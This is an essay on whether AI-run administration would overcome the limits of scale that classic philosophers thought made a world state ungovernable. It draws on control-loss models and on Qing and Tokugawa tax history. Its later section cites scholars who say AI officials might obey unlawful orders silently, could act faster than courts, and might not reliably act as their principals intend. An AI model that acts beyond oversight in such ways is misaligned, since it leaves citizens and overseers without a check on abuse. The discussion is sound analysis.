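# Whether AI-enabled administration removes the limits of scale that made a world state ungovernable

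## The claim that laws weaken as a state grows

A world state is a single government, whether a monarchy or a republic, with supreme power over all people and territory. Philosophers have long discussed it as a cure for war, since it would have no other government to fight. Many of them have also rejected it, and one of the oldest objections is that government becomes weaker, more expensive or less lawful as its territory and population grow. A scale limit is anything that causes this effect.

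The classic statements of this claim date from the eighteenth century. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), matched each form of government to a size of territory and held that a very large empire needs a despot. Rousseau, in "The People (Continued)", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), listed the burdens a state takes on as it expands. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), applied the idea to the whole earth, arguing that a world state would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy.

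All three wrote when most orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and when people had to handle every report, judgment and tax demand. The telegraph sped up messages long ago, but the dependence on people lasted much longer. AI-enabled administration addresses that dependence by using AI to gather and analyse information, decide cases and carry out orders, all of which officials used to do. Whether this would make rule on a world scale workable is a separate question from whether it would make such rule more despotic, and the answer to both could be yes.

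### Montesquieu's three rules

Montesquieu sorted governments by who holds power and how. In a republic, the people or certain families hold it. In a monarchy, a prince holds it but governs through established laws. In a despotism, one person rules "according to his own will and caprice". In Book VIII of *The Spirit of the Laws* (chapters 16, 17 and 19), Montesquieu assigns each a natural size.

Montesquieu argued that a republic has to be small. In a large one, some men own great fortunes and lose their moderation, and some offices are too great to entrust safely to one person. Such men soon think they can become great by oppressing their fellow citizens, and the public good gives way to "a thousand private views". In a small republic, people see the common interest more easily, and abuses spread less far and have fewer protectors. His example is Sparta, which he thought lasted so long because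 it kept the same territory after all its wars.

A monarchy should be moderate in size. In a very large one, the great nobles live out of the prince's sight and keep courts of their own, and laws and customs protect them from sudden punishment. They may throw off their allegiance because they have nothing to fear from "too slow and too distant a government". The danger comes from legal process as well as distance, because a prince who respects that process cannot punish a rebellious noble overnight.

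Montesquieu argues that a large empire requires a despot. The ruler must decide quickly to make up for the distance his orders travel, and fear must keep far-off governors from neglecting their duties. The law must come from a single person and change continually, because a larger state faces more unforeseen events. He treats despotism as necessary to hold so much land together, whatever the ruler's character, because speed, fear and one person's changeable will make up for what administration at a distance lacked. A government that could get prompt action, honest governors and adaptable rules by other means would no longer need a despot for these reasons, though it might still end up with one.

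His evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He claims that Asia's wide plains produce great empires that only severe servitude can hold together, while Europe's natural divisions form moderate states that the rule of law helps to survive. He adds that no history of Asia contains a single trace of a free spirit, which is too sweeping to count as evidence. Comparing two continents also cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

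Montesquieu also described confederation as a way around the problem. At the start of Book IX, he wrote that a small republic falls to a foreign force and a large one to an internal defect, but that several small republics can join together. If someone seizes power in one member state, the others can resist with forces the usurper does not control, and if abuses arise in one part, the sound parts can reform them. He cited Holland, Germany and the Swiss cantons as examples. A limit on the size of a single centralised state therefore does not necessarily apply to a federation of the same extent, and much of the later argument over Kant depends on that difference.

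### Rousseau's list of costs

Rousseau begins by comparing the state to the human body. Just as nature limits the height of a well-made man, a state has a best size, neither too large to be governed well nor too small to maintain itself. Beyond that size, he argues, every extension loosens the social tie.

He starts with the cost of administration. Each city has its own administration, as does each district, each province, and each of the great governments and viceroyalties, with the supreme administration above them all. The people pay for every tier, and the higher tiers cost more. They get worse government than a single authority would give them, and the state has hardly any resources left for an emergency.

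Enforcement suffers too. The government acts with less vigour and speed when it has to secure obedience to the laws, correct abuses or stop a revolt that begins far away. Affection fades as well: people care less for rulers they never see, for fellow citizens who are mostly strangers, and for a country that looks to them like the whole world. (In a world state it would be the whole world.)

Rousseau argues that the same laws cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, but that different laws cause confusion among people who live under the same rulers, deal with one another constantly and intermarry. He says these people end up not knowing whether their inheritance is their own.

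The rulers have too much business to see anything for themselves, so clerks govern in their place. Distant officials try to escape the central authority or deceive it, and controlling them uses up the energy that should have gone into the people's welfare. Such a state eventually "falls crushed under its own weight".

In Rousseau's account, a growing state spends more and more of its power on running itself, even without a wicked ruler. Several of the problems he lists make each other worse, since a new tier of officials also has to be watched. He supports the list with an analogy (a weight grows heavier at the end of a longer lever) but gives no cases or figures, so the list is better treated as a set of hypotheses than as a finding.

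Rousseau sets one strong reason for growth against these drawbacks: neighbouring states press on each other, and a weak one risks being absorbed. He ranks this below the reasons for staying small, because it depends on outside circumstances, while good government depends on the state's own constitution. A world state would have no neighbours, so by Rousseau's reasoning it would have all the drawbacks of size and no use for the defensive strength that size brings. It would need some other advantage, which for Kant was the end of war.

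### Kant's two predictions

Kant raised the matter in several works, and three passages show how his reasons varied. The earliest is in the essay *On the Common Saying* (1793), at 8:310 (volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition). He argues that just as violence among individuals drives them to accept public law, constant war should drive states into a cosmopolitan constitution, a common legal order under one head. But if universal peace of this kind is even more dangerous to freedom, because it leads to "the most fearful despotism", he says states must settle for a federation under a law of nations that they have agreed on. He remarks that such despotism has arisen more than once in states that grew too large, but names none of them.

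The best-known passage is in *Perpetual Peace*, at 8:367. Kant concedes that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation prevents hostilities, but he still prefers this to a merger of all states under one power that has outgrown the rest and become a universal monarchy. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) points out that in eighteenth-century usage "universal monarchy" meant a supreme power over other states and did not imply a king. Kant objects to such a monarchy because "the wider the sphere of their jurisdiction, the more laws lose in force". He warns that despotism follows, chokes the seeds of good and finally sinks into anarchy. He hoped for a peace that rests on a balance between active, competing forces, rather than the peace of despotism, "the churchyard of freedom", which comes from the exhaustion of all forces.

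In the third passage, section 61 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:350), Kant writes that international right can hold definitively only in a universal union of states. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), counts this among the signs that Kant kept a world federation as his ideal. But Kant also holds that a union covering too vast an area could no longer govern or protect its members, an objection based on incapacity rather than despotism.

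Kant thus makes two predictions, that a world state becomes despotic and that it then collapses. A government whose laws have lost their force can still be despotic if its ruler has other means of control. In Montesquieu's large empire, general rules are no longer effective, so the ruler relies on personal command and fear. Collapse comes when command fails too. In his *Anthropology* (1798), which Fang quotes, Kant defines despotism as law and force without freedom, and anarchy as law and freedom without force. A despotism that becomes an anarchy has therefore lost its force, and Rousseau's overloaded administration offers one account of how this happens. Kant himself spells out neither the step to despotism nor the step to anarchy.

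Each prediction could come true without the other. A world government might be feeble from the start and never become tyrannical, or it might be despotic and last. A lasting despotism is worse than anything in Kant's sequence, where the despotism eventually ends. AI makes it a serious possibility, because tools that keep a ruler's orders from losing force with distance could remove a cause of collapse without removing the causes of despotism.

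The American philosopher John Rawls later adopted the argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Following Kant, he held that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their autonomy, though he treated as alternatives what Kant had described as two stages. Kleingeld objects that the appeal to Kant let Rawls skip the question of whether a world federation would be desirable.

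### Two meanings of despotism

Kant calls a government despotic when the ruler's private will replaces public law, which is a more exact meaning than the ordinary one of cruel rule. He also separates who holds sovereign power from how they govern, so a monarchy can be republican in his sense and a democracy can be despotic. Fang finds two versions of despotism in Kant's work.

One version of the claim concerns the form of government. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant defines a republic as a state that separates executive from legislative power, and a despotism as one in which the ruler carries out laws he made himself. A despotism may have published laws, but nobody can rely on them because the ruler can change them as he applies them. Montesquieu had already argued that there is no liberty where one person or body both makes and executes the laws, because it may pass tyrannical laws in order to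 execute them tyrannically. Kant calls democracy "in the strict sense" a despotism for the same reason. Fang takes him to mean ancient democracy, in which the assembly that made the laws also governed directly.

The other version concerns the content of the laws. A state can separate its powers, publish its laws and follow them exactly, yet still be despotic if the laws serve a private or partial interest. Kant's standard is the general will, which requires laws to be ones that everyone could rationally agree on. Good intentions do not meet this standard, and Kant calls a paternalistic government, which treats its subjects like children who cannot tell what is good for them, "the greatest despotism thinkable".

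An AI system that applied the same published rules in every province might meet the formal standard better than any body of officials has, but the rules could still fail the standard of content. Even the formal gain is uncertain. Fang explains that Kant thought a monarchy easier to reform than a direct democracy because a monarch has to govern through other people. They need public rules to guide them, so even a selfish ruler's will takes on a fixed and public form. A ruler who governed through AI systems would still have to instruct them, but could do so in private and change the instructions overnight.

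### What Kant objected to

Scholars disagree about what exactly Kant found wrong with a world state, and the answer decides how much better administration could matter.

Kleingeld thinks the objection is to coercion. On Kant's view any legal order is better than none, so even a despotic state is an improvement for individuals leaving the state of nature, the condition without common laws. But states already have a legal order at home, and a union imposed by the strongest could destroy rights that the citizens of a weaker and juster state enjoy. Even if well meant, such a union would override a people's right to make its own laws. Kleingeld denies that Kant thought a "state of states", a federation with power to enforce its laws, was more likely to be despotic than its members. In her account, he wanted a voluntary league first, as a step towards that federation. Fang reports that Arthur Ripstein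 similarly reads the line about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

Another part of *Perpetual Peace* gives this reading some support. Kant forbids one state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and absorbing it destroys it as a moral person. None of these methods is violent, so the wrong seems to lie more in disposing of a people as if it were property than in bloodshed.

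Fang rejects this reading. He argues that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, and that Kant himself accepted that civil societies have usually begun in violence. In the 1793 passage, Kant describes a condition of peace that *leads to* despotism, which suggests that the danger arises after the founding. Fang concludes that any world state, even a voluntary and republican one, would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary state, mainly because its affairs would be too remote to keep citizens engaged in public debate, and partly because it would have no rivals to restrain its ruler.

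Fang also rejects two other readings. B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think the despotism lies in a single state's disregard for the differences among its peoples, but Fang replies that Kant never made political unity depend on a shared culture. Ingeborg Maus thinks Kant was concerned with the largest territory that democracy can cover. Fang answers that Kant did not regard democracy as the cure for despotism.

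The wording of 8:367 favors Fang over the coercion reading. Kant gives the range of government as his reason, which he would hardly have mentioned if he objected only to the manner of conquest. But the same sentence also counts against Fang's own emphasis, since Kant writes there of laws losing force, not of citizens losing interest. Fang reconstructs his account of public life from Kant's other writings. The two scholars are also partly discussing different things. Kleingeld's denial concerns a federation that keeps its member states, while the passage in *Perpetual Peace* concerns a merger that dissolves them. Kant could consistently have feared the merger because of its size and hoped for the federation.

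If Kleingeld is right, better administration doesn't answer the objection, because a forced union is wrong however well it is run. AI is directly relevant, though, if the problem is size itself. Fang grants that technology can solve the problem of effective government but doubts that it would help participation as much, because rulers have more motive and resources than citizens to use new tools.

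### The separate causes

"Laws lose force" can refer to several different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Faster messages, for example, do not help when a governor reads an order and ignores it. The table breaks the claim down into the causes given by Montesquieu, Rousseau and Fang's reading of Kant.

| Cause | Effect on lawful rule | Who argues it | What AI-enabled administration would have to do |
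|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Orders and penalties reach distant places too late | Montesquieu, Rousseau | Turn reports into decisions quickly enough to keep up with local events |
| Layers | Each tier of officials costs money and stands between the centre and the people | Rousseau | Do the work of the middle tiers without creating new tiers to supervise it |
| Disloyal officials | Distant governors neglect, evade or exploit their orders | Montesquieu, Rousseau | Carry out orders faithfully, or expose the officials who do not |
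| Hidden conduct | The centre cannot see abuses and plots among strangers | Rousseau | Find real offenders in a whole population without accusing masses of innocent people |
| Diverse places | One law fits badly everywhere, and many laws cause confusion | Rousseau | Fit rules to local conditions and keep them public and predictable |
| Weak participation | Citizens lose sight of the common interest and stop checking their rulers | Montesquieu, Rousseau, Fang | Give people both the means and a reason to judge laws made far away |

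## Distance, delay and layers of officials

Delay and layers of officials would weaken a large state even if every official were honest. Loyal officials cannot follow an order that has not reached them, and they can misread one that has passed through six offices. Delay and layers also help disloyal officials hide what they do, because a ruler who hears of trouble late and at third hand has difficulty telling bad luck from theft. Most of the evidence comes from empires that governed by letter, and from what happened when the telegraph replaced some of those letters.

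### Madison's answer

James Madison, one of the drafters of the US Constitution, gave an early reply to the argument from size. Opponents of the Constitution had quoted Montesquieu to argue that the thirteen states covered too much territory for one republic. In Federalist No. 14, a newspaper essay of 30 November 1787, Madison answered that they had confused a republic with a democracy. Citizens of a democracy meet and govern in person, so its territory can extend only as far as the most distant citizens can travel as often as public business requires. A republic "may be extended over a large region" because only its representatives have to make the journey.

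Madison then calculated that the union averaged about 870 miles from north to south and 750 from the Atlantic to the Mississippi. That made it only a little larger than Germany, or than Poland before its neighbours partitioned it, and both had held national assemblies. American delegates had been meeting almost continuously for thirteen years, and those from the farthest states had missed no more sessions than those from nearby. He expected better roads and new canals to shorten the journeys further. By this test, the whole earth is now more compact than the America of 1787, since a delegate can fly between almost any two capitals within about two days.

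However, a legislature that assembles easily can still pass laws that nobody carries out a thousand miles away. Madison's separate answer to that problem was to give the general government power over a limited list of subjects and leave everything else to the states. He conceded that his opponents would have had some ground for their objection if the plan had abolished the state governments. The merger of states that Kant feared would abolish them. Madison's essay is therefore a good argument for a world federation with a short list of powers, but a poor one for a single world administration.

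### From sailing ships to the telegraph

*A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) traces how far the time a message took to travel one way between Britain and India fell under British rule.

| Period | Route | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
| 1850s | Steamship, with a land crossing of Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 1865 | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | Just over 6 days on average |
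| 1870 | British undersea cable | About 6 hours |
| End of the century | British undersea cable | 1 to 2 hours |

When mail went by sail, a letter between Britain and India took a year, and sometimes two, to get a reply. News of the Indian uprising of 1857 still took forty days to reach London. By 1870 a message took six hours, several hundred times less than by sail.

The telegraph did help the British in war. Trunk lines already connected India's main cities when the uprising of 1857 began, and the correspondent of *The Times* thought that without them the British commander would have lost the effect of half his force. The British had reasons to praise an expensive new system that had helped them win, but his judgment is plausible because orders to move troops are short and urgent and need little explanation.

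In everyday government, the telegraph could shorten the delays caused by distance but not those caused by bureaucracy. In 1852 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who brought the telegraph to India, complained to London about the slowness of public business. He blamed both distance and the number of officials and boards, with their endless references and further correspondence.

The governor of the island colony of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had to report everything he did to the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London, who could overrule him. A letter took about a month each way, so the governor usually acted first, and London approved or objected afterwards. Telegrams later took about four hours, so London could, in principle, forbid a decision before it took effect. Historians have long supposed that the telegraph gave London this advance control.

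Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, read the colony's telegrams alongside its letters and memos and concluded that the telegraph did not transform colonial government. Letters remained the main medium in both number and importance, and officials repeated in letters what they had already telegraphed. Some telegrams made sense only to someone who had read the earlier correspondence. In 1890, for example, the governor telegraphed only that a certain M Clark recommended his son. The telegraph did make late consultation possible. In 1873, the governor wired London about payments to discharged riflemen a week before the bill for them passed.

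Ceylon was one small colony, and London might have sent more orders to a larger or more rebellious one. Still, the case suggests why vastly faster communication could increase control only modestly. To overrule a governor sensibly, London had to know what he knew, and it got most of that knowledge from his own long letters.

Economists have done little to measure such effects elsewhere. *Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025) calls the influence of information technology on state capacity "relatively underresearched" and examines whether the telegraph helped late imperial China learn about natural disasters and relieve famines.

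A government that pays for fast communication may be unable to keep it from its critics. In India, not even the British government could afford to run the cables for official messages alone, so the companies sold space to traders and news agencies. Headrick argues that the resulting flow of news helped to undermine British rule. Reports of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 encouraged Indian nationalists, and later reports of Gandhi's campaigns brought together people from regions that had known little of each other.

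### A model of control loss

Dalhousie's boards and references are examples of the second problem, the layers between the top and bottom of an organisation. The standard model comes from the American economist Oliver Williamson, who asked why firms do not grow without limit. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he attributed this limit to control loss, the share of a leader's intention that disappears as orders and reports pass through a firm's levels.

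The model needs only a few quantities. Let α (alpha) be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, a number between 0 and 1. Let s be the span of control, the number of subordinates one superior directs, and let N be the number of workers at the bottom. Counting down from a single head, each step multiplies the number of people by s, so the number of steps is the logarithm of N to the base s. The number of levels, n, is one more than the number of steps. If every step passes on the same fraction, the share of the leader's intention that reaches the bottom is

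A = α^(n − 1)

and the control loss is 1 − A. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, illustrate the multiplication with two unequal steps. If 90% of an instruction survives the first step and 95% of that survives the second, 85.5% arrives.

Williamson had two reasons for expecting a loss at each step. One came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. The other reason was limited attention. A fully occupied executive can take in news from an added division only by giving up detail about the old ones, and the instructions going back down become less detailed too. Williamson expected this loss even with loyal subordinates, and a greater one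 where subordinates have aims of their own.

A firm's size is limited because each extra level lowers output per worker while hardly changing cost per worker. The level multiplies the workforce by s and the wage bill by nearly as much, but it multiplies useful output by only α times s. If work done exactly as intended is worth twice what it costs, and α is 90%, the organisation would start to run at a loss at seven steps, when only 48% of the intention arrives. A firm can stop growing before that point, but a world state can't because it has to govern everyone.

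### The world in Williamson's model

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose there is one front-line official for every 100 people. A world of 8 billion then needs 80 million front-line officials, and a country of 80 million needs 800,000. If each superior directs 10 people, orders take about 8 steps to reach the front line in the world administration and about 6 in the country. If each superior could direct 100, the world administration would need only 4 steps.

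| Share passed on at each step | Country of 80 million, span of 10 | World, span of 10 | World, span of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 6% | 24% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% | 66% |
| 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

In the middle row, 43% of the leader's intention reaches the bottom of the world state, compared with 53% in the country. The gap is small for a population a hundred times larger because each tenfold increase adds only one step. Each doubling of the population reduces the government's control by about 3% of its previous level, whether the state has one million people or four billion.

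The model's government therefore does not suddenly fail at any size. India and China each govern about 1.4 billion people, and on these figures a government that grew from that size to cover the whole world would lose about 8% of its control. Anyone who believes that layers alone make a world state impossible has to explain why India can be governed despite its layers. Layers might still contribute to the decline Kant predicted, but only gradually.

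The same arithmetic weakens Rousseau's complaint about the expense of many tiers. With a span of 10, every 10 front-line officials need one superior, every 100 need one more above those, and so on. The total approaches one superior for every nine front-line officials, whether in a large country or a world state. Officials in higher tiers cost more each, but they are so few that cost per citizen barely rises with size, unless salaries rise from tier to tier almost as steeply as numbers fall. Rousseau's claims about the quality of government at the bottom hold up better.

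In the table, widening the span from 10 to 100 raises the world figure from 43% to 66%, assuming that α stays at 90% while each superior takes on ten times as many people. But van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that control at each step tends to be better when spans are narrow, because a superior with fewer subordinates can give more time to each. In this example, the gain disappears if the wider span lowers α from 90% to 81%. More accurate work at each level can substitute for fewer levels, since an administration that kept its eight steps and raised α to 95% would also reach 66%.

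### Where the model misleads

The span of control varies within real organisations. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a hierarchy that tries to limit both wages and delays in decisions. In the model, the best spans widen towards the bottom, and they become more equal as speed matters more and wages less. Varying the span changes the number of levels somewhat, but that number still grows logarithmically.

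A more serious weakness is the assumption that a message garbled at an intermediate level is never corrected. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could limit errors and let organisations grow indefinitely. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. They are right about a chain in which each person sees only the last person's version, as with Bartlett's owl. But a government can send everyone the original. A printed statute reaches a village clerk in the same words the legislature used, and a citizen who reads it can object when the clerk departs from it. Layers of officials therefore distort general public laws less than private commands, which is a reason to doubt that a larger state must rely more on command and less on law.

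In 1978 Calvo and Wellisz raised another objection, that if employees cannot tell when their superiors are checking on them, the number of layers does not limit how large the hierarchy can grow. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this result depends on some very strong assumptions, and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. The 1978 argument is still useful because it covers how supervision works, which Williamson's single fraction α leaves out.

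Time might make matters worse than Williamson supposed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior who uses slightly wrong information to decide what to ask a subordinate, and so gets slightly worse answers each time. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision rounds, control collapsed suddenly and at an unpredictable moment. This resembles the final collapse Kant predicted, but it depends heavily on how fast the answers deteriorate. No collapse occurred when the quality of answers fell in simple proportion to the quality of questions. Collapse appeared only when the researchers made the answers deteriorate faster than that, a change they defend with experiments on memory and rumour. They grant that the simulation proves nothing. It also models only one superior and one subordinate, so the result would apply to a village council as well as a world state, although a longer chain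 has more places where a collapse could start.

α measures obedience to the person at the top, whatever that person wants. If the leader's orders are unlawful, control loss protects the public. For a related reason, the economists Debin Ma and Jared Rubin treat weak administration in imperial China as a restraint on its rulers.

### Taxes and distance in Qing China

Qing China (1644–1911) is a useful case for studying these effects because one emperor governed hundreds of millions of people through a single civil service. Sng (2011) argues in *Size and Dynastic Decline* that the empire's size weakened it through the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully see what they do.

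The emperor's agents were about 1,500 county magistrates, who collected taxes and judged disputes. They could add unofficial charges to a tax bill and keep the proceeds. The emperor had a long-term interest in leaving peasants enough to live on, because overtaxed peasants rebelled. Magistrates had much less reason to care, because their terms usually lasted three years. If the emperor could not stop the unofficial charges, he had to lower the official tax so that peasants could afford both.

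Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, put this into equations. A magistrate who adds a surcharge θ (theta) to a harvest worth Y gains θY and risks a fine X. His risk depends on A, here the chance of an audit, and on D(θ), the chance that an audit detects a surcharge of that size. He raises the surcharge until a little more would cost him as much in expected fines as it brings in, which happens when

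Y = A × D′(θ) × X

where D′(θ) is the rate at which detection becomes likelier as the surcharge grows. The ruler's attention is limited, so the chance that he audits any given region falls as the number of regions rises. The magistrate then takes more, and the ruler has to take less.

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of detection rises with the square of the surcharge, and peasants revolt if they lose more than 40% of the harvest. In a small state, frequent audits might hold the surcharge to 5%, so the ruler can tax up to 35%. A large state that audits each region half as often gets a surcharge of 10% and can tax only 30%. If the harvest doubles while the fine stays the same, officials gain twice as much from any given surcharge, and the surcharges rise to 10% and 20%. Both rulers must take a smaller share, but their revenue still grows because the harvest is larger. If the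 harvest doubles again, the surcharges reach 20% and 40%. The small state's revenue keeps growing, but the large state can no longer collect any tax without provoking a revolt.

To test the argument, Sng compared China's prefectures, the districts one tier above the counties, in about 1820. Land tax per head and the number of counties in a given area both fell with distance from Beijing along the imperial postal routes. Both results held after adjustment for population density, and chance alone would produce a pattern so strong less than 1% of the time. Counties still thinned out with distance when Sng excluded the prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres from Beijing, about a third of the total. Distance from the former capitals of Kaifeng and Nanjing did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that it was not left over from earlier dynasties. The published version, *Size and dynastic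 decline* (Sng 2014), keeps the conclusion that the state taxed and administered lightly, especially far from the capital.

The decline in revenue relative to population also fits this explanation. China's population grew from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850, while the number of counties hardly changed. According to Sng, the state's revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685, 5.4% in 1753 and only 2.3% in 1848. The fall began during a long period of peace and growth, well before the wars with Britain and the great rebellions of the nineteenth century.

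Peasants did not enjoy low taxes as a result. Sng cites an estimate that magistrates' unofficial income in the early nineteenth century was 45 million taels of silver a year, when about 40 million taels of tax silver reached the treasury. The law prescribed sixty blows of a heavy bamboo for an official who extorted even one tael, but very few of the more than 400 officials impeached for corruption between 1736 and 1795 were prosecuted. The law had lost force as Kant described, and neither the emperor's absolute power nor the fear that Montesquieu thought essential to a large empire had made up for it.

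### The comparison with Japan

Sng and Moriguchi compare this record with Japan's under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who headed the country from 1600 to 1868. The shogun directly governed only his own domain, and some 260 lords kept almost complete control of the rest. The main part of China was nearly 90 times as large as the shogun's domain.

| | Qing China | The shogun's domain |
|---|---|---|
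| Tiers of government | 4 | 2 |
| Local magistrates | About 1,500 | 40 to 50 |
| Urgent message between major cities | Up to 10 days for 1,000 km | 4 days for about 520 km |
| Tax as a share of income, around 1840 | At most 2% | More than 15% |
| Copper coins minted per person a year, later 1700s | 15 | 35 |
| Grain reserves per person, 1751 (in *koku*, about 180 litres) | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| Grain reserves per person, 1843 (in *koku*) | 0.030 | 0.046 |

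Messengers travelled at similar speeds in China and Japan, so China's disadvantage was the distance they had to cover. China nevertheless started ahead in grain reserves, which shows that a vast state with eighteenth-century communications could run a better famine-relief system than a compact one, at least for a time. Its stocks then shrank, as the model predicts for a large state with a growing economy, while Japan's grew.

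Some scholars attribute China's low taxes to the absence of rival states of equal strength, since war is what usually drives governments to raise money. Others point to the Confucian ideal of the benevolent ruler who taxes lightly. But neither explains why China taxed less than Japan, which was also at peace and Confucian, and if anything China faced more military danger, from Inner Asia. A third explanation is that imported silver caused inflation, which reduced the real value of taxes fixed in silver. Sng and Moriguchi reply that revenue also fell in periods of deflation. Sng adds that the ideal of benevolence and the difficulty of controlling officials may have worked together, since an emperor who knew that officials would turn any tax rise into a heavier burden on the poor had practical reasons to keep taxes low.

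The comparison between prefectures is stronger evidence than the one between countries. All of China's prefectures had the same emperor, official ideology and foreign enemies, so these can't easily explain why taxes fell with distance from Beijing, though they could still explain why taxes were low everywhere. The pattern also doesn't prove that monitoring was the cause, since a court might, for example, station more officials near the capital for its own protection.

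Another advantage for Japan was that its rulers taxed whole villages and made the households in each one jointly responsible, which gave magistrates fewer chances to squeeze individual peasants. China had once used a similar system, but it broke down as people moved to the empire's inner frontiers. Size may have contributed to that breakdown, but through a different mechanism from the one in the model. Sng and Moriguchi acknowledge that other effects of geography might account for part of the difference, and that evidence of corruption is hard to find.

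The shogun's domain was only one part of Japan, and smaller domains often taxed even more heavily. The lord of Aizu took 50 to 55% of the harvest when the shogun's average was 34%. Japan as a whole had no large administration, so it avoided the problems of running one. It resembled the confederation Montesquieu recommended, except that a lord ruled each member. Rulers were therefore the first to benefit from small size, and people in these strong little states paid far more in official tax than the emperor's subjects did.

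### What faster messages and wider spans would change

The time a message takes to travel stopped being a serious obstacle to world government when the undersea cables opened, so AI can add very little there. The remaining delay comes from people reading reports, checking them and deciding what to do, and AI could have a large effect on that.

Governments in China and Japan once let ordinary people report abuses by officials directly to the ruler. In Japan the shogun's government investigated each petition and punished false ones, and the system lasted until the end of the regime. In China the emperors Qianlong and Jiaqing both invited petitions, received far more than they could handle, and reversed their policies. Some petitioners killed themselves outside the palace gates to get attention. An AI system that could read and sort complaints from billions of people would remove the limit on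 volume that these emperors faced. Finding out which complaints are true would be harder, since someone may have to investigate on site.

In Sng and Moriguchi's model, all the disadvantages of size follow from the assumption that a ruler with more regions audits each of them less often. If AI could examine every county's accounts every month, that assumption would fail, and a large state could hold its officials to the same standard as a small one. Adding human auditors would not achieve this so easily because, as Sng notes, a dictator who creates an agency to watch the existing ones must then watch the new agency too. Whether AI systems would themselves carry out orders faithfully is a separate problem.

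As the worked example showed, wider spans of control would help only if supervision of each subordinate did not get much worse as the number of subordinates grew. AI might make this possible by summarising reports and picking out the cases that need a superior's attention. But a summary is another step at which information can be lost, so a leader who relies on one has not really removed a level from the chain.

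Some disadvantages of distance also remain now that communication is fast. Sng and Moriguchi cite Giroud (2013), who found that manufacturing plants became more productive and more profitable when travel from headquarters became quicker. These firms already had telephones, so the gain presumably came from managers visiting more often. Campante and Do (2014) found more corruption in American states whose capitals are isolated from where most people live, and Olsson and Hansson (2011) found a weaker rule of law in larger countries in a sample of 127. Comparisons between countries or states cannot rule out every other cause, but these findings would be unlikely if distance mattered only because it delayed messages. Cheap communication has not led states to merge, either. There are more of them now than in 1945.

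Reports can be false however quickly they arrive. In 1781 Qing investigators discovered that officials in the north-western province of Gansu had for some time been reporting droughts that never happened and pocketing the relief money. The governors and magistrates had agreed on the story, so the reports that reached Beijing were consistent. A telegraph line would have delivered the same reports sooner, and if the government had had fewer tiers, fewer officials would have had to take part in the fraud.

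## Replacing distant officials with AI systems

Montesquieu thought fear made the governors of a large empire do their duties, but fear did not stop Qing magistrates from overcharging. AI might let a government replace such officials with systems that have no relatives to enrich and no career to protect. If those systems followed instructions faithfully without threats, a ruler could be obeyed at a distance without being a despot.

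### The case for AI officials

Once an AI system can do a magistrate's work, a government can run a copy in every county and check one design instead of 1,500 people. Each copy receives the centre's instructions in their original wording, so in Williamson's model every official is one step from the top. The government can record everything the copies read and write, and it can take just an afternoon to change how all of them behave. Unlike a magistrate, an AI system keeps no money for itself, and complete records make audits cheap.

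*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda that a group of legal scholars published in Lawfare, predicts that AI officials in the United States "may be perfectly obedient" to the president and the president's senior officers. Today's president oversees a fragmented bureaucracy whose staff have their own motives, but a future one might command many loyal, coordinated AI systems that apply the president's preferences to decisions at every level. The scholars also expect AI to favour central control in general, because a government can take charge of data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more easily than of the skills of millions of workers.

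They present this as a danger. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and sometimes tell the press or the legislature about abuses, as happened with the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI officials would by default do neither, since governments will want systems that obey and keep secrets. They could also act too fast for a court to stop them. Replacing human officials with AI could therefore help a ruler control his administration but make it harder for the public to restrain him.

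The threat of punishment might not control AI officials. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies can hold people to account only because people respond to penalties, since they hate to spend part of a limited life in jail and care about promotion. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says it is unclear whether sanctions would deter AI agents at all, since their motivations may differ greatly from ours. If not, a ruler would have to rely on how developers had built the system. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, state that developers do not yet know how to make AI systems that reliably act as their principals intend. Perfectly obedient AI officials are therefore still a forecast, and there are reasons to doubt that a ruler would keep control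 even with them.

### The chancellor trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for the problem at the ruler's court rather than in the provinces. Niu separates the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, which depends on processing information. A ruler can keep the right to decide but lose the capacity to govern to whoever controls his access to documents. Niu calls the ruler's inability to check what reaches him the "verification gap" and uses three episodes from Chinese history to show how others exploit it.

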